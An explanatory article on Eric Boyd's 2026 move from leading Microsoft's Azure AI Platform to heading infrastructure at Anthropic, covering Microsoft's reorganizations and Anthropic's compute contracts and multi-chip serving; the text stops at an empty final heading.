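# Eric Boyd's move from Microsoft's Azure AI to Anthropic in 2026

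## Who is Eric Boyd, and what did he run at Microsoft?

Eric Boyd is an engineering executive who spent nearly 17 years at Microsoft, where he led the AI platform of Azure, the company's cloud business, for about a decade. On 7 April 2026 he announced on LinkedIn that he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to lead its infrastructure team. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026) linked the hire to growing use of Anthropic's services.

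Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. They need enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the power and buildings to run them. Labs can build some of this themselves, but they also rent from cloud providers, companies that own datacentres around the world and sell access to them. Microsoft's Azure is one of the largest cloud providers.

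AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that makes chips usable for training and inference. In training, which produces the model, thousands of chips work on a single task for weeks or months, and a fault in one can stall the rest. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The system handles a vast number of small tasks, each with a person or program waiting on it, so operators can't shut it down for a weekend to fix it. Boyd has spent much of his career on systems that answer requests at scale, and his early ones at Microsoft served advertisements.

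### From search ads to AI

Boyd spent about nine years at Yahoo and left in 2008 as vice president of platform engineering, according to a summary of his LinkedIn profile in CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*. An undated conference biography from MIT Technology Review instead lists ten years at Yahoo, along with a computer science degree from MIT and a job as vice president of engineering at Mochi Media, an advertising startup that Shanda Games bought. Several of the 2026 reports omit the Mochi Media job.

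Boyd joined Microsoft in 2009 to create a search advertising team in Silicon Valley, and moved to Bellevue, near the company's headquarters, in 2011 to lead development of Bing Ads. His teams there built the large-scale serving systems and the data analysis behind the paid ads on Microsoft's search engine. This was useful preparation for AI infrastructure because an ad system has to pick an answer for each search in a fraction of a second, for millions of people, and Microsoft loses money whenever it fails.

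In 2015 he took over the AI Platform, the Microsoft engineering group that runs the systems on which customers and Microsoft's own teams build and deploy AI models. CRN reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted him to lead the Azure AI team in 2018, but the conference biography dates his whole role from 2015. In September 2017 eWeek gave his title as corporate vice president of AI Data and Infrastructure, so the earlier job may have been mostly about internal systems, and the 2018 promotion may have added the products that Azure sells. That would reconcile the dates, but it is a guess.

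Boyd was a corporate vice president in 2017 and still held that title on 20 March 2023, when he spoke to shareholders in Microsoft's *IR Fireside Chat Series* (2023). He was president by 5 March 2026, when Bloomberg Intelligence's podcast episode *Microsoft on Getting Beyond the Pilot Phase* (2026) introduced him that way, a month before he turned up at Anthropic. GeekWire's report on his departure, which said he "became president of the AI Platform in 2015", and Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*, which likewise had him as president for more than a decade, are both wrong about the title.

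Boyd got the new title at some point in those three years. In November 2025, BizTech (2025) described Asha Sharma, a colleague in the same division, as "president of CoreAI Product", so Microsoft was using the title there by then, but the month of Boyd's own change is unknown. The error probably arose because people who get a new title without changing jobs often enter only the latest one on LinkedIn, which makes it appear to cover the whole stint.

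### What the AI Platform did

Boyd described his job in a podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, recorded around the time ChatGPT came out. His group made tools for people who train their own models, chiefly Azure Machine Learning, which outside customers rented and Bing and Office also used. The group also built speech, vision and language models, which Microsoft sold as Cognitive Services. Customers' software could call these models over the web, so customers didn't need to know how to train one. Products usually went to Microsoft's own teams first. The speech recognition that customers could rent also transcribed calls in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software.

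Boyd's group also ran the internal systems that managed GPU clusters, which are large sets of GPU machines joined by a fast network, for teams across Microsoft. These systems decided which team got which part of a cluster, for how long, and what happened when a machine failed partway through a job. Boyd told investors in the 2023 talk that Bing, Office and much of the company's internal training all drew on the same pool of GPUs. Sharing the pool means that chips one product leaves idle at night can go to another team's training job, but everyone competes for the same chips when they run short.

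Boyd's group later became responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud partner at the time. The service gave businesses access through Azure to GPT-3 and its successors for text, Codex for computer code, and DALL-E 2 for images. More than 1,000 customers were using it by March 2023, according to Jessica Hawk, who ran marketing for Microsoft's data and AI products and appeared with Boyd in the talk.

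Later the group delivered what is now Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), a single service where customers can choose among models from many makers, run them and build on them. Microsoft has counted more than 11,000 models in it. Foundry IQ, a related set of tools, brings a company's own data to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Without such tools, a model has no information about the company's contracts or stock levels. Boyd spent part of the March 2026 podcast on this problem of getting the right context to the model. He also talked about model routing, in which software sends each request to whichever model suits it, so that customers don't pay for the most expensive one every time.

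Microsoft itself was another large customer of Boyd's engineers. *Eric Boyd posts*, Microsoft's author page for him, gives the team's mission as delivering the "Copilot Stack", the software layers beneath the Copilot assistants that Microsoft sells to consumers and businesses.

### One request, from a car dealer to a GPU and back

CarMax, an American used-car dealer, wanted a web page for every make, model and year of car, with a summary of what owners had written in their reviews. It used GPT-3 through the Azure OpenAI Service to write the summaries. Hawk reported CarMax's estimate that its editors would have needed 11 years to do the same work. When Boyd told this story, he liked to use his own first car as the example, a 1986 Ford Tempo he remembered as "a piece of garbage". If CarMax's software requested the Tempo's page, the request would follow much the same path as on any large cloud.

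1. Before the first request, CarMax's developers choose a model and a region of the world in which to run it. They can't have every combination. When GPT-5 reached Azure in August 2025, Brady (2025), in *What’s new in Azure AI Foundry*, listed two launch regions, one in the eastern United States and one in Sweden, and customers had to register for access. Someone at Microsoft has to load copies of the model onto enough GPUs in each region beforehand, which means forecasting demand for a product that nobody has used yet.

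2. CarMax's server sends the owners' reviews, with an instruction to summarise them, to a web address at Azure. Software there checks that the sender is a paying customer and hasn't gone over its limit. This step has nothing to do with AI, but if it breaks, the customer can't reach the model at all, however healthy the GPUs are.

3. Other software screens the text for content that the service forbids, and may screen the answer on its way back. Content safety was among the products of Boyd's team.

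4. A load balancer, a program that spreads work across machines, looks for a copy of the model with room to spare. If one machine has failed it has to pick another, and quickly. If traffic is climbing, the system needs to start more copies, and it can only do that where there are free GPUs. Boyd named failovers and load scaling among the things his platform handled so that customers wouldn't have to.

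5. The GPUs do the work. A large model may not fit on one chip, so engineers spread each copy over several. The model reads the reviews and then produces its summary in small pieces of text, with another pass through the model for each piece. To keep the chips busy, the system usually processes requests from many customers together.

6. The summary goes back to CarMax. The system records how much text it handled, for the bill, and how long it took, so that an engineer on call can notice when answers start to slow down.

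Most of the money is spent on Step 5. Boyd told investors that his teams could "dramatically reduce the cost" of serving a model between the first version they received and the one they put into production. He gave no figures, so this remains the company's own claim, but the methods he listed are standard. Engineers rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run on each chip, to suit the hardware. They also divide the model's work into stages across several GPUs and machines, as on an assembly line, so that no chip is idle while another finishes. A gain of a few percent matters a great deal when it applies to every customer request, because the company then needs to buy fewer chips.

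Boyd told the same audience that customers would want their data close to the model, since "the speed of light is a factor". For a long answer, GPU processing time usually adds more delay than distance. Customers may also have legal reasons to care about location. Microsoft has kept adding regional options since Boyd left. In July, Microsoft (2026) launched an Asia-Pacific "Data Zone" alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

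### Fifteen hundred people inside CoreAI

Until January 2025, the AI Platform belonged to Microsoft's Cloud + AI division. On 13 January, Microsoft (2025) published *Introducing CoreAI*, a memo in which Nadella (2025) told employees he was creating a new engineering division, CoreAI – Platform and Tools, to build the full set of software that Microsoft and its customers use to make and run AI applications. The new division took in Boyd's group, the developer tools division and some teams from the office of the chief technology officer. It also took charge of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant.

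Jay Parikh became its head, and the memo named Boyd as one of four leaders reporting to him. Parikh had been Facebook's global head of engineering and infrastructure, according to his biography in *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026). Boyd therefore ended his time at Microsoft working for someone who had held a job similar to the one Boyd was about to take.

Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*, citing Bloomberg, reports that about 1,500 people worked under Boyd by the end of his time at Microsoft. That is a large engineering group, though a small part of the company.

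The memo also helps show where his responsibilities stopped. Nadella listed "AI Supercomputer" as a separate team, from the chief technology officer's side, and left the cloud infrastructure business with Scott Guthrie, who ran Cloud + AI. A Microsoft article about the machines on which OpenAI trained its models describes work on networks, cooling systems and backup generators. Boyd appears in it to explain that Azure now offers customers that kind of system. Redmond Magazine's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* credits him with overseeing "the hardware and software engineering" behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure. This probably overstates his role in hardware. Microsoft's own descriptions of his team mention managing GPU clusters, but not building datacentres or finding the electricity for them.

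### What running other companies' models teaches

Someone who has run a service like this for years knows how large models fail under load, how to get more answers out of the same chips, and how to ration GPUs among competing teams. Boyd also dealt with big corporate customers, who want to know where their data goes and what happens when the service is down. A frontier lab with fast-growing business sales needs both kinds of experience.

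Redmond Magazine suggests that Boyd arrived with detailed knowledge of Anthropic's technical requirements, after several years of leading the engineering that hosted its models. It can't have been several years, because Microsoft only began offering Claude through Foundry in November 2025. A listing in the Foundry catalogue also doesn't prove that Microsoft's engineers ran the model, since the catalogue includes models that partners host themselves. Boyd surely learned something about Anthropic's needs in those months, but it's hard to tell from outside how much.

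Boyd's group at Microsoft trained its own speech, vision and language models and supplied tools and chips for other people's training runs, but he did not lead the training of a frontier model. Researchers at OpenAI chose GPT-4's design and data, and decided how long to train it and what to do when a run went wrong. A cloud provider receives the finished model and makes it cheaper and more reliable to serve. At a lab, the people who run the infrastructure work beside those still changing the model, and both groups want the same chips.

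In 2024, a former Microsoft executive told Business Insider, in remarks relayed by Windows Central, that the old Azure AI group was "basically just tech support for OpenAI" and that Boyd was in effect maintaining the OpenAI service. The executive spoke anonymously and thought that several of the group's products were effectively dead. Microsoft's page on Boyd still lists one of them, Azure Cognitive Search, under the name AI Search. The criticism has some force, since the group had once hoped to be known for its own models. But that work was relevant to Boyd's next job, because keeping a frontier lab's models running for paying customers is a large part of what Anthropic hired him to do.

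## When did he leave, and was it part of Microsoft's March 2026 reorganization?

In the week of 30 March 2026, Boyd announced that he was leaving Microsoft, about two weeks after the company reorganized the teams behind its Copilot assistants. Neither Boyd nor Microsoft appears to have publicly linked his departure to the reorganization, and the changes Microsoft announced did not affect his group.

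| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Microsoft makes Asha Sharma, a president in Boyd's division, head of its gaming business |
| 12 March | Rajesh Jha, head of the division behind Office and Windows, announces his retirement |
| 17 March | Microsoft combines its consumer and business Copilot teams under Jacob Andreou |
| 30 March to 3 April | Boyd says farewell on LinkedIn and doesn't name a new employer |
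| 7 April | Boyd announces that he has joined Anthropic |
| 8 April | News comes out that Julia Liuson, another president in Boyd's division, will retire |

### Dating the farewell

If Boyd kept to the schedule in his farewell post, he wrote it between Monday 30 March and the morning of Friday 3 April 2026. The post said of his next job only that there was "more to come next week", and he named Anthropic on Tuesday 7 April. GeekWire reported the post in a *Tech Moves* column that led with the retirement of Joy Chik, another Microsoft president. The series' index page dates that column to the Friday morning.

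Friday 3 April is the safer date for the first report of Boyd's exit, though the post itself may be a few days older. GeekWire's wording on 7 April was "last week", which fits that Friday. Thurrott wrote on 7 April that GeekWire had reported the exit "a week ago", which would make it 31 March, but GeekWire's column that day led with a different departure from Microsoft.

Boyd's last working day at Microsoft isn't public. On 3 April, GeekWire still described him as leaving, and four days later he wrote that he was joining Anthropic "today", so any break between the jobs was short. His destination first became public that day, through his post and a Bloomberg story.

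### What Microsoft changed in March

Microsoft announced two large changes that month, five days apart. On 12 March Jha told employees that he would retire after more than 35 years at the company, hand over on 1 July and stay on as an adviser. According to *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*, four executives (Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna, Pavan Davuluri and Ryan Roslansky) would report directly to Nadella, and nobody would take over Jha's whole job. Jha's leadership team had until June to work out who would decide what, in time for Microsoft's new financial year in July. Jha said that he and Nadella had been working on the succession "for some time".

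The Copilot change followed on 17 March. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman told employees that Microsoft would combine its separate organizations for the consumer and business versions of Copilot. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that had been in charge of the consumer version. Nadella argued that assistants were moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks, and that customers would get more from this if Copilot worked the same way across all of Microsoft's apps.

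Nadella divided the combined effort into four "pillars":

1. The Copilot experience, meaning the assistant as users see it. Andreou took charge of its design, engineering and growth. He had joined Microsoft from Snap, the social media company, the year before, and now reports to Nadella.
2. The Copilot platform, which Nadella didn't define. Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna lead it.
3. The Microsoft 365 apps, such as Word and Excel, under the same three people.
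4. AI models, under Suleyman.

Three of the four executives who took over Jha's responsibilities, all but Davuluri, appeared again in the Copilot plan announced five days later. The two announcements look like parts of one redesign of Microsoft's Office and Copilot business, which Boyd didn't run.

Suleyman said in his message that giving up most of Copilot would let him "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, and in November 2025 Microsoft had set up a unit under Suleyman to pursue it. He promised world-class models over the next five years, including versions tuned for businesses, and said these would make Microsoft's AI products cheaper to run. He kept some involvement in Copilot, since Andreou had a secondary reporting line to him and both sat on a new Copilot leadership team with Roslansky, Clarke and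 Lamanna.

Journalists gave a less flattering reason for the merger. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) described Microsoft as rushing to improve its assistant and get more people to use it. *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (Panda, 2026) attributed the change to slower-than-expected adoption. Neither Nadella nor Suleyman put it that way, but usage figures support the journalists' explanation. GeekWire reported that the business version of Copilot had 15 million paying users, about 3% of the people who use Microsoft's office software at work.

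The March arrangement soon changed. By late August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) was describing Ali Farhadi, who had stepped down as head of the Allen Institute for AI in March, as the leader of Microsoft's superintelligence team. On 1 October, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reported that Roslansky would leave at the end of the year and that three executives would move under Lamanna and Andreou.

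### Did any of this reach Boyd's group?

Neither Nadella nor Suleyman mentioned CoreAI, Parikh, Boyd, Azure or Foundry in the Copilot messages, and Parikh wasn't on the Copilot leadership team. According to Thurrott, Boyd still reported to Parikh and ran the AI Platform when he left. So as far as outsiders can tell, his boss and group were the same before and after 17 March.

The best argument for a connection is that the "Copilot platform" in the reorganization may have included some of Boyd's work. When Nadella created CoreAI in January 2025, he gave it the mission to "build the end-to-end Copilot & AI stack", and Boyd's engineers ran the software beneath Microsoft's assistants. In March 2026, Nadella put what he called the Copilot platform under three executives from outside CoreAI. Suleyman added that the new leadership team would treat "our models and our core infrastructure as one".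 Someone in Boyd's position could have seen this as other people taking over part of his work.

This case is weak, though. The Copilot platform more likely means the layer specific to the office assistants, such as the software that connects Copilot to a company's documents, and that layer would still need someone else to run the models underneath. CoreAI also kept working on Copilot. On 28 October, Microsoft introduced the Copilot harness, for agents that use several models. Tina Schuchman, a vice president for Foundry, and Vladimir Fedorov, the chief technology officer of GitHub, signed the announcement. Both Foundry and GitHub belong to CoreAI.

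An earlier reorganization, in January 2025, did change Boyd's job, moving him out of Guthrie's division and making Parikh his boss. He stayed for almost 15 months after that.

Most reporters linked the move to Anthropic's needs instead. Fierce Network connected it with Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on datacentres, and The Decoder's *Anthropic hires Microsoft's Azure AI chief to fix its infrastructure problems* connected it with the company's struggle to keep its services running. CRN asked both companies for comment and printed no answer from Microsoft. It also quoted Boyd's farewell post, in which he called his past three years of work on language models "extraordinary". He didn't mention the reorganization, but people rarely air grievances in a farewell post, so his silence isn't strong evidence either way.

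Thurrott came closer to giving a reason on Microsoft's side, remarking that it wasn't hard to see why Boyd would leave Copilot for an AI with a better reputation. This is the writer's guess, and it concerns the product's quality, not who was in charge of it. Gadget Hacks, a smaller site, mentioned Boyd's exit alongside Microsoft's unsettled organization chart as an example of talent leaving, but offered no evidence that one had caused the other. It also said Boyd had been president of the AI Platform for nearly 17 years, but that was his whole time at Microsoft.

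Boyd joined Anthropic 21 days after the Copilot announcement, which was probably too soon for the announcement to have prompted his move. Hiring someone for a job like this usually takes weeks or months. The company holds several rounds of conversations, makes an offer, and negotiates pay and shares. The candidate also has to resign and hand over his work, which in Boyd's case included a group of about 1,500 people. A company in a hurry could do all this in three weeks, but most take longer.

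This argument is weaker if Boyd heard about the reorganization early, as senior people often do. Suleyman wrote that he had been working on the Copilot merger with other leaders "in the background for a while now". If Boyd knew about it in January, the 21 days are very weak evidence. The reorganization might also have been his final reason to leave if he was already talking to Anthropic.

The timing is only weak evidence that the Copilot reorganization prompted Boyd's departure, because Microsoft changed its leadership so often that spring. GeekWire's index lists a new head of Microsoft Research on 11 March, Jha's retirement on 12 March, Liuson's on 8 April and a new chief executive for LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, on 22 April. With Sharma's move in February and the Copilot change, that makes six announcements in about two months. The longest gap between them was 22 days, so anyone who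 resigned in that period would have done so within about three weeks of one. The reorganization probably wasn't why Boyd left, though it may have made leaving easier.

### Three presidents out of CoreAI in seven weeks

If something inside Microsoft did push Boyd out, it more likely came from his own division than from the Copilot teams. On 20 February, Microsoft announced that Sharma, president of CoreAI's product group, would become chief executive of Microsoft Gaming, the Xbox business. She replaced Phil Spencer, who was retiring. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Xbox Leadership Shake-Up Signals AI Shift* (2026) described the choice as a sign that Microsoft wanted gaming closer to its AI work. Boyd's exit became public six weeks after the announcement. On 8 April, the day after he named Anthropic as his new employer, GeekWire reported that Liuson was retiring after more than 34 years at Microsoft.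 She was president of the Developer Division, which makes tools for programmers.

Liuson and Boyd were two of the four leaders Nadella had placed under Parikh in January 2025. Liuson was to work full-time through June and then become an adviser, still reporting to Parikh. A Microsoft spokesperson called this "a thoughtful, planned decision".

The other two are harder to trace. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces New CoreAI* gave Jason Taylor's title in January 2025 as deputy chief technology officer for AI infrastructure. The Org's *Jason Taylor*, an undated entry in an online staff directory, still lists him in that job. He may well still hold it, but the entry may date from 2025. Tim Bozarth was a corporate vice president when he joined the division, and it's unclear whether he is still at Microsoft. Parikh was still executive vice president of CoreAI at GitHub Universe 2026, the coding service's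 annual conference.

Losing three presidents in seven weeks is a lot for one division, but only Boyd left CoreAI for another AI company. Sharma was promoted, and Liuson retired from a career at Microsoft that began in 1992. GeekWire described Liuson's retirement as part of a "broader wave" of changes, as Nadella tried to flatten the company's reporting structure and adjust to AI. Those changes might have made a president's job in CoreAI less attractive, but there's no direct evidence that they did for Boyd.

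### Who runs the AI Platform now?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have named a successor publicly. Two corporate vice presidents, a rank below Boyd's, are the most visible people doing parts of his old job. Schuchman leads product and engineering for the Foundry agent platform, which developers use to build agents, according to her author page, Microsoft's *Tina Schuchman posts*. Yina Arenas is corporate vice president for Microsoft Foundry, according to her page, Microsoft's *Yina Arenas posts*. She had already signed a company post with that title on 16 March, so Boyd's departure wasn't the reason she got it.

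Besides Foundry, Boyd's group managed the GPU clusters that teams across Microsoft shared, and it isn't clear who manages them now. Parikh may have divided the group among its existing vice presidents, which would fit Nadella's wish for fewer layers of management. Or he may have appointed someone without a press release, as companies often do with engineering jobs. Microsoft hadn't publicly named a replacement for Liuson either when GeekWire reported her retirement.

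## What does Anthropic's head of infrastructure do?

Boyd's title is head of infrastructure, according to Bloomberg, citing his LinkedIn post. He most likely manages the engineers and software that Anthropic relies on to train its models and run Claude on its chips, most of which are rented. He probably isn't responsible for finding land and electricity or for designing chips, since Anthropic has hired other people to do that work.

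Rahul Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, gave the other first-hand account of the hire, also on LinkedIn. According to Fierce Network's summary of his post, Boyd would build and scale the company's AI infrastructure for both research and product development. Patil added that Boyd's experience would help Anthropic "meet record demand from customers around the world". So Boyd has to satisfy both the researchers who train new models and the customers who use the existing ones. He probably reports to Patil, who became chief technology officer in October 2025 with responsibility for infrastructure and inference.

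In *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, Haranas (2026) profiled Boyd in July, three months into the job, and gave his title and Microsoft career but not his duties. The remarks quoted from Boyd's June post are about the company's culture and Claude Fable 5, a new model he had been using for two months. With so little direct evidence, the best way to infer what he does is to look at which responsibilities Anthropic has given to other people.

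### Who does which part?

| Work | Who does it | Boyd's part |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Tom Brown, a co-founder, and probably Ross Nordeen | Probably advises on what to buy |
| Securing land and power | Tim Hughes | Probably none |
| Designing and building datacentres | Outside developers, and probably John M. Wilson | Probably small |
| Designing chips | Probably Amir Salek | Probably small |
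| Running clusters | Probably Boyd | Inferred from his title and past work |
| Scheduling training and inference | Probably Boyd, with the research leaders | Inferred from Patil's post |
| Keeping the service up | Probably Boyd | Inferred from Patil's post |

The evidence is clearest for land and power, where little of the work is left for Boyd. Hughes joined in February 2026 as head of energy, leasing and land, and Haranas describes that job as securing the sites, leases and electricity for Anthropic's physical infrastructure.

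Salek came from Google's chip business in August to join what Anthropic called its "compute team". *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, tied the hire to hardware. The team's name suggests that Anthropic has separate compute and infrastructure groups, with one obtaining chips and the other making them work. The name alone is weak evidence, but this division fits the other hires. Brown was already leading the company's work on compute in 2025.

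Nordeen's role is less clear. He joined the technical staff in May and said he would "focus on compute", which could mean anything from negotiating with suppliers to setting up machines. He had built supercomputing capacity before, so he may overlap with Boyd more than the others do. Wilson was Google's head of datacentre design until he joined Anthropic in October, according to *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026). His past work suggests that he now works on datacentre buildings.

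That leaves running clusters, scheduling and reliability, which Boyd also handled at Microsoft. This process of elimination isn't conclusive, because Anthropic must have other senior engineers in charge of parts of this work, and not all of their hirings are reported. Still, it seems a better guide to his job than the reports that linked his hiring to the plan to spend $50 billion on datacentres, which he will need but other people are building.

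### From a signed contract to a working Claude

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX datacentre in Memphis. Anthropic said it expected to get more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling and networking. AI companies usually measure their contracts in power because electricity is often harder to get than chips. A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

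A contract like this gives Anthropic access to machines that don't yet run Claude. Engineers first test the machines in a new cluster and remove the faulty ones, since 220,000 GPUs will always include some. They set up security, because anyone who copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would have the model. Then they load Claude, check its answers against those from machines already in service, and gradually increase the customer traffic they send to the new cluster. Boyd probably takes over from the compute team at this point.

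Anthropic left little time for any of this. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits in Claude Code, its coding tool, for paying customers. It also stopped reducing individual subscribers' limits at peak hours. Other recent contracts helped make these changes possible, but the higher limits took effect immediately, while the new GPUs were due over the following weeks.

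Delay is also expensive. Later that month SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full rate is about $41 million a day, so Anthropic would waste nearly $290 million if its own software kept the machines idle for a week.

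### Keeping one model the same on different chips

Most companies that run large models would rather use one kind of chip. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trained and ran Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic had added AMD's GPUs by October, citing the company's S-1. Companies file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

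Anthropic argues that using chips from several suppliers lets it match each job to the chip that suits it and makes the service more resilient. The mix also reduces its dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic probably also buys from several because no single supplier could have sold it enough chips.

Using several types of chip takes a great deal of engineering. A program written for one of these chips usually won't run well on another, and often won't run at all. Each type has its own compiler, which translates the model's mathematics into instructions for the chip, and engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used kernels for each. If a researcher finds a better design for the next Claude, someone has to make it run fast on every type of chip that will be used for it.

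Even when all of that works, the chips won't give exactly the same results. To save time, they store most of a model's numbers with only a few digits and round as they go. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Different chips split long sums in different ways, so their rounding errors differ.

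A large language model does billions of such sums to produce each small piece of text. The sums give a probability for every piece that could come next. When two candidates are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. A new chip can therefore produce different text even when it works correctly, so engineers test it by checking that the probabilities agree within some tolerance and that the model does equally well on large sets of test questions.

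A real bug can be hard to tell apart from these harmless differences. In September 2025, before Boyd's arrival, Anthropic's engineers published a postmortem of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One came from the compiler for Google's TPUs, which under certain conditions could cause the system to leave out the most likely candidates when picking the next piece of text. The faults affected different platforms at different rates, so customers' complaints didn't form a clear pattern. The company's tests didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad word.

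Like the chips, the clouds differ from one another. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each has its own networks, storage and ways of handling a failed machine. A fix that works in one cloud may need changes before it works in another.

Anthropic manages all this with what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips in which cloud. Forlini reports that it took years of investment to build, so Boyd inherited it. It resembles the systems his group ran at Microsoft to share GPUs among teams, but it handles more kinds of chip, from suppliers that are also competitors. Boyd probably had little experience with TPUs or Trainium when he arrived, because Google and Amazon developed them for their own clouds.

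Even good software can't treat all this capacity as one pool. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need to keep their data in their own region. A German bank with this requirement, for example, would be unable to use idle GPUs in Memphis, even when the European ones were busy. Anthropic's contract with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe partly for this reason.

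### Research takes most of the chips

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion it spent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. That is less than $3 billion, compared with the $16.3 billion of revenue those customers brought in.

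Measured by spending, Anthropic's researchers are the biggest users of the infrastructure Boyd runs. His job also includes keeping Claude available, which is the part customers notice.

It is often easy to lend chips from small experiments to customers in the daytime and return them to researchers at night, but a large training run is harder to pause. To interrupt one, engineers save its state, clear the machines, load Claude, and reverse all of this a few hours later. The chips do nothing useful during the changeovers, and something can break at every restart. The peak-hour limits that Anthropic dropped in May suggest that it either couldn't move enough chips to customers at the busiest times or preferred not to.

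Anthropic's founders probably decide how to split compute between serving customers and development, since that means weighing this month's sales against how soon the next model is ready. Boyd's teams can ease the tradeoff by getting more out of each chip. If they had cut the cost of serving customers by a tenth, they would have freed as much as $300 million of compute in those six months.

Anthropic says in its S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its compute needs in the past. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. On that schedule, chips Boyd asked for in his first week would arrive between April and October 2027. Until then, he mostly has to work with compute ordered before he joined.

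Anthropic can get some compute faster by paying more, as it did in the SpaceX deal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it also spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo blames this spending for turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Short-term capacity usually costs more than capacity under a long contract, so this was probably an expensive way to make up for having ordered too little in 2025.

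### The contracts he has to put to work

Leaving aside a commitment to Microsoft's Azure, these are the main supply contracts that Anthropic has announced or others have reported:

| Supplier | Size | What it provides | Start | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, over $100 billion | Trainium2 to Trainium4 chips | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | TPUs | 2027 | – |
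| SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts at first; up to $120.5 billion with later deals | Nvidia GPUs | May 2026 | To 2029 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Datacentres in Texas and New York | During 2026 | – |
| Theseus Infrastructure | – | Datacentres, first in the US | – | Long-term leases |
| Volta Infra | 133 megawatts, $10 billion | Nvidia GPUs in Norway | – | Six years |

Boyd can't have had much to do with the two largest contracts by power. Anthropic announced the Google and Broadcom contract on 6 April, the day before he named his new employer. The Amazon contract followed two weeks later, and companies don't negotiate a deal that large that quickly. Anthropic said at the time that it was already using over a million Trainium2 chips and admitted that its growth had put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. At the Colossus ratio of power to chips, 5 gigawatts would run about 3.7 million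 GPUs. TPUs and Trainium chips draw different amounts of power, so this is only a rough guide to the scale.

The SpaceX contract is the least secure. Under the terms disclosed in May, either company could end it with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did, Boyd's teams would have three months to move the work onto other chips, and Anthropic would be unlikely to find that much spare capacity in time. The two companies kept signing deals until October, with payments of up to $120.5 billion according to Forlini, so neither seemed to be planning a quick exit.

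The entries also overlap, because some contracts are for chips and others are for the buildings that hold them, so adding the two together would count the same capacity twice. Fluidstack, a datacentre developer, agreed to custom-build sites for Anthropic's workloads, as Anthropic (2025) announced, but Anthropic arranged the hardware separately. Epoch AI, a research group, traced roughly $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems that Anthropic leases, and separate financing for five Fluidstack datacentres.

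Anthropic leaves even more of the responsibility for its buildings to others through Theseus, a venture it set up in August with Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian investor, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres* reports that Theseus develops and operates sites designed for Anthropic. Dina's (2026) *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* reports that the investors own and pay for the datacentres and Anthropic pays rent.

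The deal with Volta in Norway is small by comparison, but Forkast reported that it would bring in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin hardware, powered by hydroelectricity.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

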